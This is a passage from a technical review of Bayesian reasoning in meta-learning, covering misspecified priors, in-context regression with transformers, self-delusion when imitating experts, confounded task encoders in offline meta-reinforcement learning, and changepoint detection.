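The system eventually recovers if training included the new machine at all. Suppose it made up one training machine in a thousand, with L and R sharing the rest equally. While the system pulls lever 1, the log-odds of the new machine against L rise by 0.105 per pull on average. They start at about −6.2, so the new machine becomes as probable as L after roughly 60 pulls, though the system may be very sure of L in the meantime. If the new machine had made up only one in a million, this would take about 125 pulls. With a prior of exactly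 zero, the system never recovers, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, and the product is always zero.

Statisticians informally call a small but positive weight on the true task a "grain of truth". With enough time, a grain is sufficient. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, point out that many systems don't have that time. A news website may get only a few chances to recommend articles before a new reader leaves. They therefore asked how much a wrong prior costs an agent over a fixed number of steps. For Thompson sampling with a fresh draw at every step, the answer is at most

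$$2H^2 \cdot \mathrm{TV}(P, P') \cdot B$$

where $H$ is the number of steps and $B$ is the largest possible gap between the average rewards of the best and worst actions. $P$ is the distribution the tasks really come from, $P'$ is the agent's prior, and $\mathrm{TV}$ is their *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. The cost is the difference in expected total reward between an agent with prior $P'$ and one with prior $P$.

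The proof explains the square:

1. Averaged over histories, the two agents' posteriors differ by at most twice the distance between their priors.
2. A Thompson sampler chooses by drawing from its posterior, so the probability that the two agents part ways at any given step is also at most twice that distance.
3. Over $H$ steps, the probability that they part ways at all is at most $2H$ times the distance.
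4. Once they have parted ways, the wrong prior can cost at most $B$ per step, or $HB$ in total.

On the slot machine, $B$ is 0.6. If 51% of machines are L and the prior is 50%, the distance $\mathrm{TV}$ is 0.01, and the wrong prior costs at most 1.2 coins over ten pulls. Pulling the wrong lever all ten times would cost 6 coins. If 60% of machines are L, the bound rises to 12 coins, which is more than anyone could lose. The bound is informative only for fewer than $1/(2\,\mathrm{TV})$ steps. Simchowitz and colleagues also constructed priors, with far more actions than steps, for which the loss grows with $H^2$ and comes within a factor of about four of the bound. Those are worst cases, and the loss may be much smaller under ordinary priors.

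The bound is an average over the tasks that actually occur. If one machine in a hundred is of the new kind and the prior gives that kind no weight, the distance is still only 0.01. The bound is therefore just as small as before, even if the system plays terribly on every new machine.

A prior can also be wrong about how the rewards of different actions are correlated. Simchowitz and colleagues tested this with six levers and ten pulls per game. The first three levers tended to be good or bad together, as did the last three. One Thompson sampler had the right prior, and another had a fixed prior that treated the levers as unrelated. Two other agents learned their priors from earlier games, one learning only each lever's average and the other also learning the correlations between levers. Both soon outperformed the sampler with the wrong prior. After 5,000 games of exploration, the agent that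 learned the correlations performed nearly as well as the sampler with the right prior, not counting the reward it gave up while exploring. The agent that learned only averages levelled off at a much lower performance.

### When the truth has no weight

Jewson also distinguishes the two cases, noting that the prior's influence fades as data accumulate, but more data generally can't fix a model that excludes the truth. The slot machine estimate at least settles predictably on the nearest task. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) used simulated data in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* to show that even this can fail with a richer family.

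In their simplest experiment, each data point depended on a fair coin toss. On heads, the input $x$ was a random number between −1 and 1, and the output $y$ was pure noise centred on zero. On tails, the point was exactly (0, 0). The candidate models were polynomials, from a flat line up to degree 50, all assuming the same amount of noise at every $x$. That assumption was false, so no candidate was true. The flat line $y = 0$ was still clearly the best candidate, because it matched the true average and was closest to the true distribution in KL divergence. The prior gave flat lines substantial weight.

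With 100 points, the posterior's average curve bent to follow the noise, even though the points at (0, 0) lie exactly on the line the method should find and ought to make the problem easier. As the sample grew, the posterior put most of its weight on increasingly complicated curves, far from the truth. When Grünwald and van Ommen changed the data so that the noise was constant, ordinary Bayesian inference did very well.

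The trouble comes from averaging. When complicated curves all pass close to (0, 0) and spread apart elsewhere, their mixture gives a precise forecast near zero and a vague one further away. The real data have that pattern, which no single candidate can produce. The mixture therefore has a better log-loss than the best candidate, so Bayes' rule gives the curves in it more weight, even though the mixture's predictions of $y$ have a larger squared error.

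Grünwald and van Ommen took this as a counterexample to the common belief that Bayesian inference under a wrong model converges on the nearest member. The theorems behind that belief require stronger conditions than those for a correct model, and this simple-looking problem does not meet them. When a single large model replaced the list, the posterior eventually found the best member, but only after vastly more data than a correct model would need. They demonstrated the failure in simulations but did not prove it, and they say that whether it occurs in real data needs further study. The result is a concern for meta-learning because a network perfectly trained on tasks with constant noise would imitate exactly this posterior.

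Their remedy raises the probability of each observation to a power $\eta$ below 1, called the *learning rate*, so that every observation counts for less. Their SafeBayes method sets $\eta$ from the data. For the polynomials it set $\eta$ to about 0.4, and the predictions became very good. A lower learning rate would help less with the slot machine, where the posterior does concentrate, but in the wrong place. With $\eta = 0.4$, the odds of L after 50 typical pulls on lever 1 would be 256 to 1 instead of a million to one, and still rising.

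### Whether trained networks keep to the list

All of this concerns ideal Bayesian predictors whose prior is the list of training tasks. A trained network only approximates such a predictor, and its deviations from the ideal may be useful. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, using transformers that predicted a number from eight inputs.

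Each task was a set of eight coefficients, and the output was the inputs weighted by those coefficients plus some noise. The researchers drew a fixed list of tasks at random from a bell curve and trained only on that list, varying its length. Each prompt contained up to 16 examples. The main model had eight layers and saw 128 million prompts, whatever the length of the list. Two ideal predictors served for comparison:

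- The *list predictor* assumes that the task is one of those on the training list, and averages them by their posterior probabilities. It has the lowest possible error on the training tasks.
- *Ridge regression* assumes that the coefficients could be any draw from the bell curve. It has the lowest possible error on new tasks from that curve.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer matched the list predictor, performing very well on those tasks and poorly on new ones. With more training tasks, it began to outperform the list predictor on new tasks, and its predictions moved closer to those of ridge regression.

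The clearest evidence came from training the model longer on the same list of tasks. For shorter lists, this tied the model more closely to the list, as one would expect. The effect reversed at a list length somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, beyond which extra training brought the model closer to ridge regression. At 32,768 tasks, the model did as well as ridge regression even on new tasks midway between pairs of training tasks, where the list predictor did poorly.

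Predicting from the list of training tasks would have given a lower training loss, so the model solved new tasks by falling short of the training objective. Raventós and colleagues found that the transformer did better on new tasks than even a list predictor with each task blurred by the best possible amount, so imprecise memory of the training tasks doesn't seem to explain the result. They suspect that something in the training process favours the simpler general rule. A penalty on large weights lowered the threshold number of training tasks needed for this, and so did using a small model, whose threshold lay between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks.

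"Non-Bayesian" in the title means that the model departs from Bayesian inference with a prior limited to the list of training tasks. Past the threshold, it behaves like a Bayesian with a wider prior. This helps because the new tasks came from the same bell curve as the training tasks, so the wider prior happened to be the right one. In the slot machine example, a similar system would train on tens of thousands of machines with widely varying payout rates. It could learn to estimate the rates from the record of pulls, and a machine paying 0.6 and 0.9 would not be unusual. We can't tell from the experiment how the model would do on coefficients far outside the curve.

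### Unusual tasks in training

Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, studied those distant tasks. They separate two abilities, selecting the right task from the context and generalising from a limited number of training tasks. For an ideal predictor, they bound the average distance between the tasks in the posterior and the true task $\theta^*$ after $k$ examples by

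$$\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{1}{k}\,\ln\frac{1}{\pi(\theta^*)} \;+\; O\!\left(\frac{\ln k}{k}\right)$$

Here $\pi(\theta^*)$ is the density of the training distribution at the true task, and the distance is related to KL divergence, with a parameter $\rho$ between 0 and 1. The rarer the true task was in training, the more examples the predictor needs. When $\pi(\theta^*)$ is zero, an error remains in a refined version of the theorem however long the context is.

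This makes the tails of the training distribution important. A *heavy-tailed* distribution, such as Student's t, produces extreme values more often than a bell curve does. Student's t has heavier tails when it has fewer degrees of freedom. If a task is described by one number and that number is three standard deviations from the centre, $\ln(1/\pi)$ is 5.4 for a bell curve and 5.1 for a t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same variance. At ten standard deviations, the values are 50.9 and 9.7, so a system with the bell-curve prior could need about five times as many examples to make the first term of the bound equally small.

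A second theorem by Azizian and Hasan shows that the gap between a model's error on its training tasks and its error on new ones shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of training tasks. It also shows that the worst outcomes are worse when the tails are heavy. The few extreme tasks in a small training set are a poor guide to the other extreme tasks it might have contained.

Their experiments with transformers fit both predictions. In one, the model again had eight inputs, with up to 64 examples per prompt, and the researchers shifted the centre of the test tasks away from the training distribution. When training never reused a task, training on the bell curve gave the lowest error for small shifts, and heavy-tailed training gave the lowest error for large ones. When there were few training tasks, heavy tails no longer had an advantage. Longer prompts also helped less as the shift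 grew.

A shortage of training tasks did more harm on data in which the distant past affects the present. On one family of random processes with long memory, cutting the number of training tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error, even without any shift. With a shorter memory, the same cut barely changed the error. These are small numerical problems, and Azizian and Hasan measured prediction error, not the posterior itself, so their results support the account of task selection only indirectly.

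### Familiar tasks with unfamiliar inputs

A task can also be familiar while its inputs are not, as when the same animals are photographed at night. In the theory from *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, this shift in inputs adds a penalty to the Bayes gap, the model's distance from the ideal predictor. The penalty is proportional to the *Wasserstein distance* between the training inputs and the new ones. This distance is the smallest average amount that values in one distribution must move to turn it into the other. If every input increases by 0.5, the distance is 0.5, and an increase of 1 doubles the penalty.

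The posterior variance, which is the uncertainty left in the ideal prediction, does not include this extra error. The error therefore comes from the trained network, which learned to imitate the ideal predictor only where it had training inputs. This kind of departure from Bayesian prediction only makes the predictions worse, unlike the departure that let the transformers of Raventós and colleagues solve new tasks.

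### Supplying the prior in the prompt

In the designs so far, the prior is fixed once training ends. In *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026) trained a small transformer to infer its prior from the prompt. Each prompt contained 50 examples from each of 20 related tasks, followed by examples from the target task. The tasks within a prompt had coefficients scattered around a common centre, which varied between −8 and 8 across prompts. The model could therefore use the first 20 tasks to estimate which tasks were likely before processing the last one.

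For centres inside the trained range, the transformer's predictions on a linear problem almost matched those of a standard Bayesian method that received the same prompt, the correct formulas and the range from −8 to 8. For centres outside the range, the transformer did better than the Bayesian method when the final task had few examples. The Bayesian method's prior excludes these centres, while Zhu and colleagues conjecture that the transformer extrapolates past the edge of the range. A version without the 20 related tasks did consistently worse, especially outside the range.

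The extrapolation has limits. Another test varied how heavy the tails of the priors were. A transformer trained only on t distributions with about 20 degrees of freedom, which are close to a bell curve, still worked at about 2.7 degrees of freedom. It broke down at 1 and below, where the tails are so heavy that the distribution has no mean. The Bayesian method broke down in nearly the same places. Once training included heavy enough tails, the transformer came close to the ideal predictor across the whole range tested.

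Zhu and colleagues also tried the design on real climate records, predicting air temperature from place, time and elevation. The prompt could include two extra datasets from the same region at other times. When training and test data were both random samples from all of 2019, the extra datasets improved the log-loss from −2.02 to −2.33 (lower is better, and it can be negative for continuous quantities). The researchers then trained on the first half of the year, used the last two weeks of June for validation, and tested on the second half:

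| Model | Log-loss in late June | Log-loss from July to December | Squared error from July to December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without extra datasets | −1.28 | −0.39 | 0.007 |
| With two extra datasets | −2.06 | 7.13 | 1.254 |

The version with extra datasets scored better in June and far worse afterwards. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to correlations between the datasets that held in the first half of the year and failed in the second. No exact Bayesian answer exists for real weather, so the experiment can't show how far the model departed from one. But it does show that a validation score can be a poor guide to performance after a later shift. When the researchers ranked training settings by their June scores, the order was nearly the reverse of that on the test.

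## When actions are mistaken for evidence about the task

So far, only the result of each pull on the slot machine has changed the odds, not the choice of lever. Now suppose the record shows the pulls of an expert who knows which kind of machine it is and pulls the better lever nine times in ten. This expert is nine times as likely to pull lever 1 on an L machine as on an R machine, so the pull alone multiplies the odds of L by 9, while a payout multiplies them by only 4.

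A system trained on such recordings will learn to infer the kind of machine from the choice of lever as well as from the payouts. Those inferences are sound while the expert is choosing, but not when the system itself or a player with different habits chooses, because the choice of lever then has nothing to do with the kind of machine. The system may therefore misidentify the task even when the true task is in the training family and the context is long.

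### A prize and a frog

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate the error with a choice between two boxes. One box holds a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on many of these games learns to predict both which box the expert opens and what is in it.

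The model predicts well. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert opens box 1, the model predicts a prize with certainty, which is correct because this expert never misses.

Now the model plays by itself, imitating the expert. It has no information about where the prize is, so the action it samples from its own prediction is equally likely to be either box. Suppose it picks box 1. The choice goes into the context, and the model predicts the box's contents just as it did for the expert. Because the chosen box held the prize in every recorded game, the model again predicts a prize with certainty. It would have done the same if it had picked box 2, even though the correct probability is still 1/2 in either case.

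Ortega and colleagues call this a *self-delusion*. It arises because the location of the prize is a *confounder*, a hidden cause of both the expert's choice and the result. The expert's choice depended on the location and therefore revealed it, whereas the model's choice depended on a coin flip and gave no information about the location.

### Conditioning and intervening

There are two ways to update the probability of a task $T$ after an action $a$ and an observation $o$:

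$$P(T \mid a, o) = \frac{P(T)\,P(a \mid T)\,P(o \mid T, a)}{\sum_{T'} P(T')\,P(a \mid T')\,P(o \mid T', a)}$$

$$P(T \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) = \frac{P(T)\,P(o \mid T, a)}{\sum_{T'} P(T')\,P(o \mid T', a)}$$

The first formula *conditions* on the action, so the action counts as evidence about the task. The factor $P(a \mid T)$ is the probability that the expert would choose $a$ in task $T$. The second formula omits that factor and treats the action as an *intervention*, written $\mathrm{do}(a)$. The do-operator means that something outside the usual process set the action, as if a stranger had placed the expert's hand on a box. The action then carries no information about what the expert knew, but it still affects what happens next, so the factor $P(o \mid T, a)$ remains.

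In the box example, the second formula leaves the probability at 1/2 until the model sees what is inside the box it opens. The first formula breaks down if the model finds a frog. Its numerator is then zero for both locations, because an expert would never open a box containing a frog.

On the slot machine, the difference is less extreme but just as harmful. Suppose a system trained on the nine-in-ten expert picks lever 1 at random:

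| After the system's own pull on lever 1 | Odds of L if the pull counts as evidence | Odds of L if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Before the result | 9 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Lever pays | 36 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| Lever doesn't pay | 9 to 4 | 1 to 4 |

In the middle column, even a miss makes L more likely. After ten misses in a row on lever 1, a system that counts its own pulls as evidence would put the odds at about 3,300 to 1 in favor of L, when the correct odds are about a million to 1 against it.

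Ortega and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a machine with five arms. The best arm paid 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert in their model chose the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. An imitator that didn't know the best arm then played three runs of 20 rounds with each formula.

When the imitator conditioned on its own actions, it settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs. In one of these, it pulled arm 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds and collected five rewards. When it treated its actions as interventions, it tried more arms early. It then chose the best arm in at least four of the last five rounds in all three runs.

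Three runs are weak evidence, but a calculation supports the same conclusion. An imitator that is nearly sure that a wrong arm is best pulls that arm 60% of the time and the best arm 10% of the time. If it conditions on its own pulls as evidence about the task, the log-odds of the wrong arm against the best one rise by an average of 0.51 per round, so it stays wrong. If it treats its pulls as interventions instead, the log-odds fall by an average of 0.38 per round and it recovers.

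The second formula requires knowing which variable causes which, and the recordings don't contain that information. If opening a box put the prize in it, intervening on the choice would determine the prize's location, but the recorded frequencies would be the same in both cases.

A related mistake affects systems that are trained on recordings labelled with their final reward and then given a high reward as a target. Ortega and colleagues point out that choosing the target is itself an action. If some slot machines pay out more than others, setting a high target raises the probability the system assigns to being at a high-paying machine, even though no one has pulled a lever.

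### Training on the system's own choices

The remedy in *Shaking the foundations* changes who acts during training. The expert stays available but only comments:

1. The training program draws a task and reveals it to the expert but not to the system.
2. The system predicts what the expert would do and draws its own action from that prediction.
3. The expert names the action they would have taken. The program uses it to compute the system's log-loss and then throws it away. This is the *counterfactual* signal, because the expert's action never happens.
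4. The system's own action goes into its memory and takes effect in the environment.
5. The system predicts the result, and the program computes the log-loss on what actually occurs. This is the *factual* signal.

In 1,000 games with the boxes, the system opens box 1 in about 500, and about 250 of those boxes hold the prize, so training now pushes its prediction towards the correct value, 1/2. Ortega and colleagues prove that a flexible enough network trained in this way learns the second formula. The resulting agent is a posterior sampler, like PEARL. Simply copying recordings of the expert doesn't produce such an agent, however large the network and however many recordings there are.

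Ortega and colleagues also say the problem should not arise when the observations already reveal the task, as glass boxes would, because the expert's choice then adds no information and the two formulas agree. They expect many practical problems to be close to this case, with observations informative enough to make the effect of any delusion negligible. The danger is greatest when observations are ambiguous and the system can't gather more. They apply the argument to language models too, since a model's own earlier text goes back into its context and can affect how it interprets later evidence.

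The drawback of this remedy is that the expert must be available to comment on situations that the system's own mistakes have created. With only recordings, training soon stalls. If the system picks box 2 where the recorded expert picked box 1, the recording doesn't include what would have happened next. Switching to another recording that starts with box 2 doesn't help, since it may come from a different task. More recordings wouldn't help either, because the hidden task influenced all of them. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues called this an open problem.

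### Recordings that give the task away

*Offline meta-reinforcement learning* has to work under this restriction. It trains an agent entirely on recordings from many tasks, often collected by a separate behaviour policy for each task. Engineers use it where letting an untrained agent experiment would be dangerous or expensive. An encoder usually estimates the task, as in PEARL.

Suppose the slot machine recordings come from experts who always pull the better lever. Every L recording shows lever 1 paying 80% of the time, and every R recording shows lever 2 paying at the same rate. An encoder can sort these recordings perfectly by which lever was pulled, while the payouts don't help because they follow the same pattern in both. If a new player then pulls lever 1 on an R machine and keeps losing, the encoder still classifies the machine as L.

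A deeper defect in the recordings is that nobody ever pulled lever 1 on an R machine. The recordings would look exactly the same if there were only one kind of machine, with both levers paying 80%, and two groups of players with different habits. No method can recover what the untried lever pays from such data. *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* calls this *identifiability* problem "MDP ambiguity", after the Markov decision process, the formal description of a reinforcement-learning task. It credits Dorfman and colleagues (2021) with observing that an agent may be unable to tell which task produced a recording if the recording lacks the transitions that would distinguish the possible tasks.

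One solution is to make the recordings from different tasks overlap. *Robust Task Representations for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* (Yuan and Lu, 2022) describes how Dorfman and colleagues did this. They ran the same policy in different tasks and copied transitions from one task to another, replacing the rewards with those the other task would have given. On the slot machine, each record of lever 1 on an L machine would gain a copy showing what lever 1 pays on an R machine. The encoder could then tell the two records apart only by their payouts. But this requires extra data and known reward rules. Changing the rewards also isn't enough when the tasks differ in their physics, such as the weight of the robot's legs, because the recorded movements would be wrong too.

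An encoder may rely on habits even when the recordings do contain enough evidence to identify the task. Li, Yang and Luo (2020), in *FOCAL*, train their encoder by comparing pairs of task estimates $z_i$ and $z_j$:

$$\mathcal{L}(z_i, z_j) = \begin{cases} \|z_i - z_j\|^2 & \text{if they come from the same task} \\[4pt] \dfrac{\beta}{\|z_i - z_j\|^n + \epsilon} & \text{if they come from different tasks} \end{cases}$$

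where $\beta$, $n$ and $\epsilon$ are positive constants. The loss pulls estimates from the same task together and pushes the rest apart, but it places no restriction on how the encoder tells the tasks apart. Yuan and Lu give the example of a robot whose recordings always show it heading for its goal. The direction of travel identifies the goal, so the encoder can reach a low loss without using the rewards at all.

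Li and colleagues justify their design by assuming that the same action in the same state always leads to a different outcome in each task, so any single transition would identify the task. The cheetah tasks don't quite satisfy this, since a speed of 1.0 earns the same reward whether the goal is 0.6 or 1.4. Even where the assumption holds, it only guarantees that the outcomes are sufficient to identify the task, not that the encoder will use them.

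Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Scrutinize What We Ignore*, restate a theorem that makes the difference precise. It uses *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The information that a task estimate $z$ contains about its context $C$ has two parts:

$$I(z; C) \;=\; I(z;\, \text{outcomes} \mid \text{states, actions}) \;+\; I(z;\, \text{states, actions})$$

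Given the state and action, the reward and next state depend only on the task. Which states and actions occur also depends on the policy that collected the data. According to the theorem, FOCAL's loss trains the encoder to capture both how rewards and next states depend on the state and action, and which states and actions occur. Yuan and Lu's method trains it to capture only the former.

The second part resembles the factor $P(a \mid T)$ in the first of the two posterior formulas. In both cases, a hidden task influenced the recorded actions, and the system keeps treating actions as clues about the task after that influence has gone. This parallel is an interpretation of two separate lines of work, as neither Yuan and Lu nor Zhang and colleagues cite *Shaking the foundations*. The errors also differ in that the imitator is misled by its own actions, while an encoder can be misled by anyone's.

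### Contexts from other tasks' runners

Yuan and Lu tested how much damage this does. Each of their several simulated robot problems had 20 training tasks and 20 test tasks. They trained a separate policy on each task and recorded everything it did while learning. They then trained meta-learning agents on the recordings from the training tasks.

In the easy version of the test, the context for a new task came from that task's own recording. In the hard version, it came from running a policy in the test task that had been trained on an arbitrary task and saved at an arbitrary stage of training. On the cheetah problem, for example, the context could come from a robot that had learned to run at a speed of 2.5 when the goal was 0.5. The rewards in that context were still correct and showed how far the robot was from its goal. Yuan and Lu also tried contexts from a policy that moved at random.

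The table gives the average total reward on the cheetah problem, where scores closer to zero are better. CORRO is Yuan and Lu's method. Offline PEARL is PEARL trained on recordings, with no extra training signal for its encoder. The supervised encoder was trained to predict the true goal speeds.

| Method | Context from the task's own recording | Context from policies for arbitrary tasks | Context from a random policy |
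|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised encoder | −31.6 | −32.1 | −37.6 |
| Offline PEARL | −31.2 | −242.7 | −35.4 |
| FOCAL | −38.0 | −204.1 | −41.6 |
| CORRO | −33.7 | −89.7 | −42.9 |

Offline PEARL had the best score in the first column and the worst in the second, and FOCAL did little better. Yuan and Lu conclude that both almost failed to identify the task. The supervised encoder learned from the same recordings and its score barely dropped, which suggests that the rewards in the recordings contained enough evidence to identify the task, and that the other encoders had apparently learned to rely on something easier than the rewards.

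All four methods did well with random movement, as the last column shows, so an unfamiliar policy doesn't always confuse the encoder. This is probably because each recording begins with a policy that has barely started to learn. At that stage the robots move in much the same way in every task, so the encoder has to use the rewards to tell the tasks apart. A context from a skilled runner is more likely to mislead the encoder because it strongly resembles the recordings of a different task.

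The size of the effect depends a great deal on the problem and the method. The cheetah was the worst case. Offline PEARL lost only about 9% of its score when a four-legged "ant" robot had to walk in a given direction, and less than 4% on two problems where the robot's physics varied. FOCAL, however, lost about half its score on the ant problem.

### Removing the recorder's habits

CORRO makes an agent's habits useless for identifying the task. Its encoder first processes each transition separately, so it can't pick up patterns in how a whole run unfolds. CORRO trains the encoder by *contrastive learning*, in which a network learns by telling matching pairs from non-matching ones. The encoder receives a real transition and has to recognise another from the same task among a set of fakes. Each fake has the same state and action as the real one but a different reward or next state, so only the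 outcome can distinguish them.

The fake transitions come either from a generative model, which learns from all the recordings together what outcomes are plausible, or from adding random noise to the reward. On the cheetah problem with the hard contexts, CORRO scored −89.7 with the generative model and −84.5 with random noise. A version without fakes, which compared real transitions from different tasks, still scored −97.6. FOCAL still scored only −208.2 when it was given the contrastive loss but kept encoding whole runs. Yuan and Lu attribute much of the gain to processing single transitions.

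The generative model failed on a simpler problem, in which a point moves towards a goal on a plane. The recorded policies moved in different directions, so most state-action pairs appeared in only one task's recording. The model could reproduce only the outcome from that task, so it produced almost no useful fake examples. The resulting score was −9.4, compared with about −9 for a random policy and about −5 for an ideal one. Adding noise to the reward worked much better, scoring −6.4, because it didn't require the recordings to overlap.

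Nakhaeinezhadfard, Scannell and Pajarinen (2024), in *Entropy Regularized Task Representation Learning for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, try to remove information about the recorded policy's habits directly from the task estimate. Their method, ER-TRL, adversarially trains a generator to imitate recorded actions, given the state and the task estimate, and a discriminator to tell the imitations from the recorded actions. If the estimate reveals how the recorded policy behaves, the generator can produce a narrow range of actions. The encoder is therefore trained to make the generated actions more varied, which means including less information about the policy in the estimate. ER-TRL also keeps FOCAL's distance loss, since an estimate with no information at all would perfectly satisfy the goal of hiding the policy.

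FOCAL and ER-TRL were tested both with recorded contexts and with contexts that each agent collected by acting on a default task estimate. Scores were scaled so that a random agent gets 0 and an expert gets 100. In the hardest ant problem, where the test directions lay outside the training range, FOCAL fell from 48 with recorded contexts to 4 with its own, and ER-TRL fell from 55 to 28. When the ant had to reach familiar goal points, ER-TRL scored 93 with its own contexts and FOCAL scored 77. Both scores were about 15 points lower than with recorded contexts, so ER-TRL performed better on this problem but was not much less sensitive to the change in contexts.

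Removing habits should matter most where the experts' habits differ from task to task. Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues checked this by measuring how far apart the expert policies were in each environment. The gain from their adversarial term correlated with that distance, at 0.75 on familiar tasks and 0.69 on unfamiliar ones. With so few environments, neither correlation was statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.058 and 0.086).

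Zhang and colleagues address a different weakness in the same kind of system. Training usually alternates between the encoder and the policy, with one update each. Every encoder update changes the task estimates that the policy has learned to act on. They call this *task representation shift*, and prove that a round of training is certain to improve the agent only if the gain from the policy update is at least

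$$\frac{2R_{\max}L_z}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,2\,|Z_2 - Z^*| + |Z_2 - Z_1|\,\big]$$

Here $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are the encoder's estimates before and after its update, $Z^*$ is the best possible estimate, and $L_z$ measures how strongly the policy reacts to a change in the estimate. The first distance is the encoder's remaining error. The second is how far the update moved the estimate, so even an update in the right direction can temporarily disrupt the policy.

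Their remedy is to control how often the encoder is updated relative to the policy, for example once for every two or three policy updates. They tried five schedules with three kinds of encoder training, and the usual one-to-one schedule never gave the best final performance. Updating the encoder less often improved performance in more cases than updating it more often. They report statistically significant differences between the best and worst schedules, but choosing the best and worst of five after seeing the results makes such differences easier to find. The test contexts came from the tasks' own recordings, so the experiments don't show how well these encoders would work on data collected by another policy.

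*Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Flow-Based Task Inference and Adaptive Correction* introduces a method called FLORA. PEARL's estimate of the task is a single bell curve, which can settle between two tasks. FLORA passes a bell curve through a chain of reversible transformations, called a *flow*, that can bend it into other shapes, such as one with a separate peak for each task. FLORA had the highest average success rate on all eight robot-arm problems. When the arm had to push an object to a target, FLORA succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 46% for FOCAL and 17% for ER-TRL. When it had to slide a plate, the figures were 73%, 62% and 39%, with margins of error above 30 points. FLORA also corrects overestimated action values, so its lead isn't due to task inference alone.

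ER-TRL's low scores here may be due to the contexts, which came from the test tasks' own recordings. When the policy that collected the data behaves the same way in training and in use, its actions help identify the task, and a method that ignores them loses useful information. FLORA's developers instead suggest that ER-TRL's generator was unstable in training. Either way, a ranking of methods on familiar contexts is a poor guide to how they would rank on contexts from another policy.

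*Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces MetaSTAR, the newest of these methods. It trains a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen next from past events and the agent's actions. The same transformer makes these predictions and estimates the task, so training favours information about outcomes over information about who was acting. The policy then trains on runs simulated by the world model. Each run starts from a segment of recorded data, which gives the model evidence about the task before it starts generating. MetaSTAR's developers report better results than earlier methods when rewards are rare or tasks lie outside the training range.

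They argue that predicting outcomes filters out the recorder's habits. But MetaSTAR also uses FOCAL's distance loss, which, by the theorem that Zhang and colleagues restate, rewards the encoder for capturing those habits, so the two parts of its training may work against each other. Prediction also can't fill a gap in the recordings. If the slot machine experts never pull the worse lever, a world model that is accurate on the recordings will predict that both levers pay 80% of the time. The policy could then practise on imagined machines indefinitely without learning that one of the levers pays only 20% of the time.

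## When the task changes without notice

Suppose someone swaps an L machine for an R machine while the system is playing. The earlier payouts are now evidence for the wrong task. If the system pulled lever 1 twenty times before the swap, it saw 16 payouts and 4 misses on average, a net count of 12 in favour of L. That makes the odds of L $4^{12}$, or about 17 million to 1. After the swap, lever 1 pays only 20% of the time, so the count falls by an average of 0.6 per pull. Returning to even odds takes about 20 more pulls, during which the system keeps pulling the wrong lever and earns 0.2 coins per pull instead of 0.8.

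Recovery takes about as long as the old task lasted, so 1,000 pulls on the L machine would take another 1,000 to undo. The system's arithmetic is correct for the machines it trained on, because none of them ever changed and an old result was as informative as a new one.

### Allowing for a switch

Now suppose the system assumes a 5% chance that the machine changes kind before each pull. It updates the odds after every result as before, and then adjusts them to allow for a possible switch:

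$$O' = \frac{kO + 1}{O + k}, \qquad k = \frac{1-h}{h}$$

Here $O$ is the odds of L after the latest result, $O'$ is the odds for the next pull, and $h$ is the assumed chance of a switch. With $h = 0.05$, $k$ is 19, and $O'$ stays below 19 however large $O$ becomes, because even a system that was certain of L after the latest result must assign a 5% chance to a switch before the next pull.

Two misses in a row are then enough to change its mind, even from the ceiling:

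| | Odds of L after the result | Odds of L for the next pull |
|---|---|---|
| Before the misses | | 19 to 1 |
| After one miss | 4.75 to 1 | 3.84 to 1 |
| After two misses | 0.96 to 1 | 0.96 to 1 |

Even an endless run of payouts takes the odds on this machine only to about 14 to 1, so they don't reach the ceiling. After a swap, the system changes levers within about three pulls on average, instead of 20.

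*Pupil diameter encodes the idiosyncratic, cognitive complexity of belief updating* uses the same rule, written in logarithms, to model people predicting which of two sources will produce the next tone. *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments* (Glaze, Kable and Gold, 2015) describes this kind of updating as a leaky accumulator with bounds, because old evidence fades and the total can't pass a limit. The study found that people learned the rate of change imperfectly but then made decisions in line with the model.

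A system that expects the task to switch will raise false alarms and be less certain when nothing changes. Any two pulls of lever 1 on an L machine have a 4% chance of both missing. If the machine never changes, a system that assumes a 5% switch rate still favours R about 6% of the time, however long it plays. It also never puts the probability of a payout from lever 1 above 0.77, although the true rate is 0.8.

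Over 1,000 pulls on an unchanging machine, the false alarms cost about 35 coins. If the machine then turns into an R, a system that ruled out switches loses about 600 coins before it recovers. A lower assumed switch rate reduces the false alarms but slows recovery. At one switch in a thousand pulls, the odds are capped at 999 to 1, and it takes five misses in a row to bring them from there to below even.

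### Estimating how long the task has lasted

With only two tasks, the odds are all the system needs to remember. If the payout rates could take any value, it would have to estimate them from the record, and so would need to know how much of the record belongs to the current machine. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, solve this by keeping a probability for every possible *run length*, the number of past results that came from the current task. With a constant chance $\lambda$ of a new task at each step, the update is

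$$b_{t+1}(0) = \lambda, \qquad b_{t+1}(r+1) = (1-\lambda)\,\frac{b_t(r)\,P(x_t \mid \text{last } r \text{ results})}{\sum_s b_t(s)\,P(x_t \mid \text{last } s \text{ results})}$$

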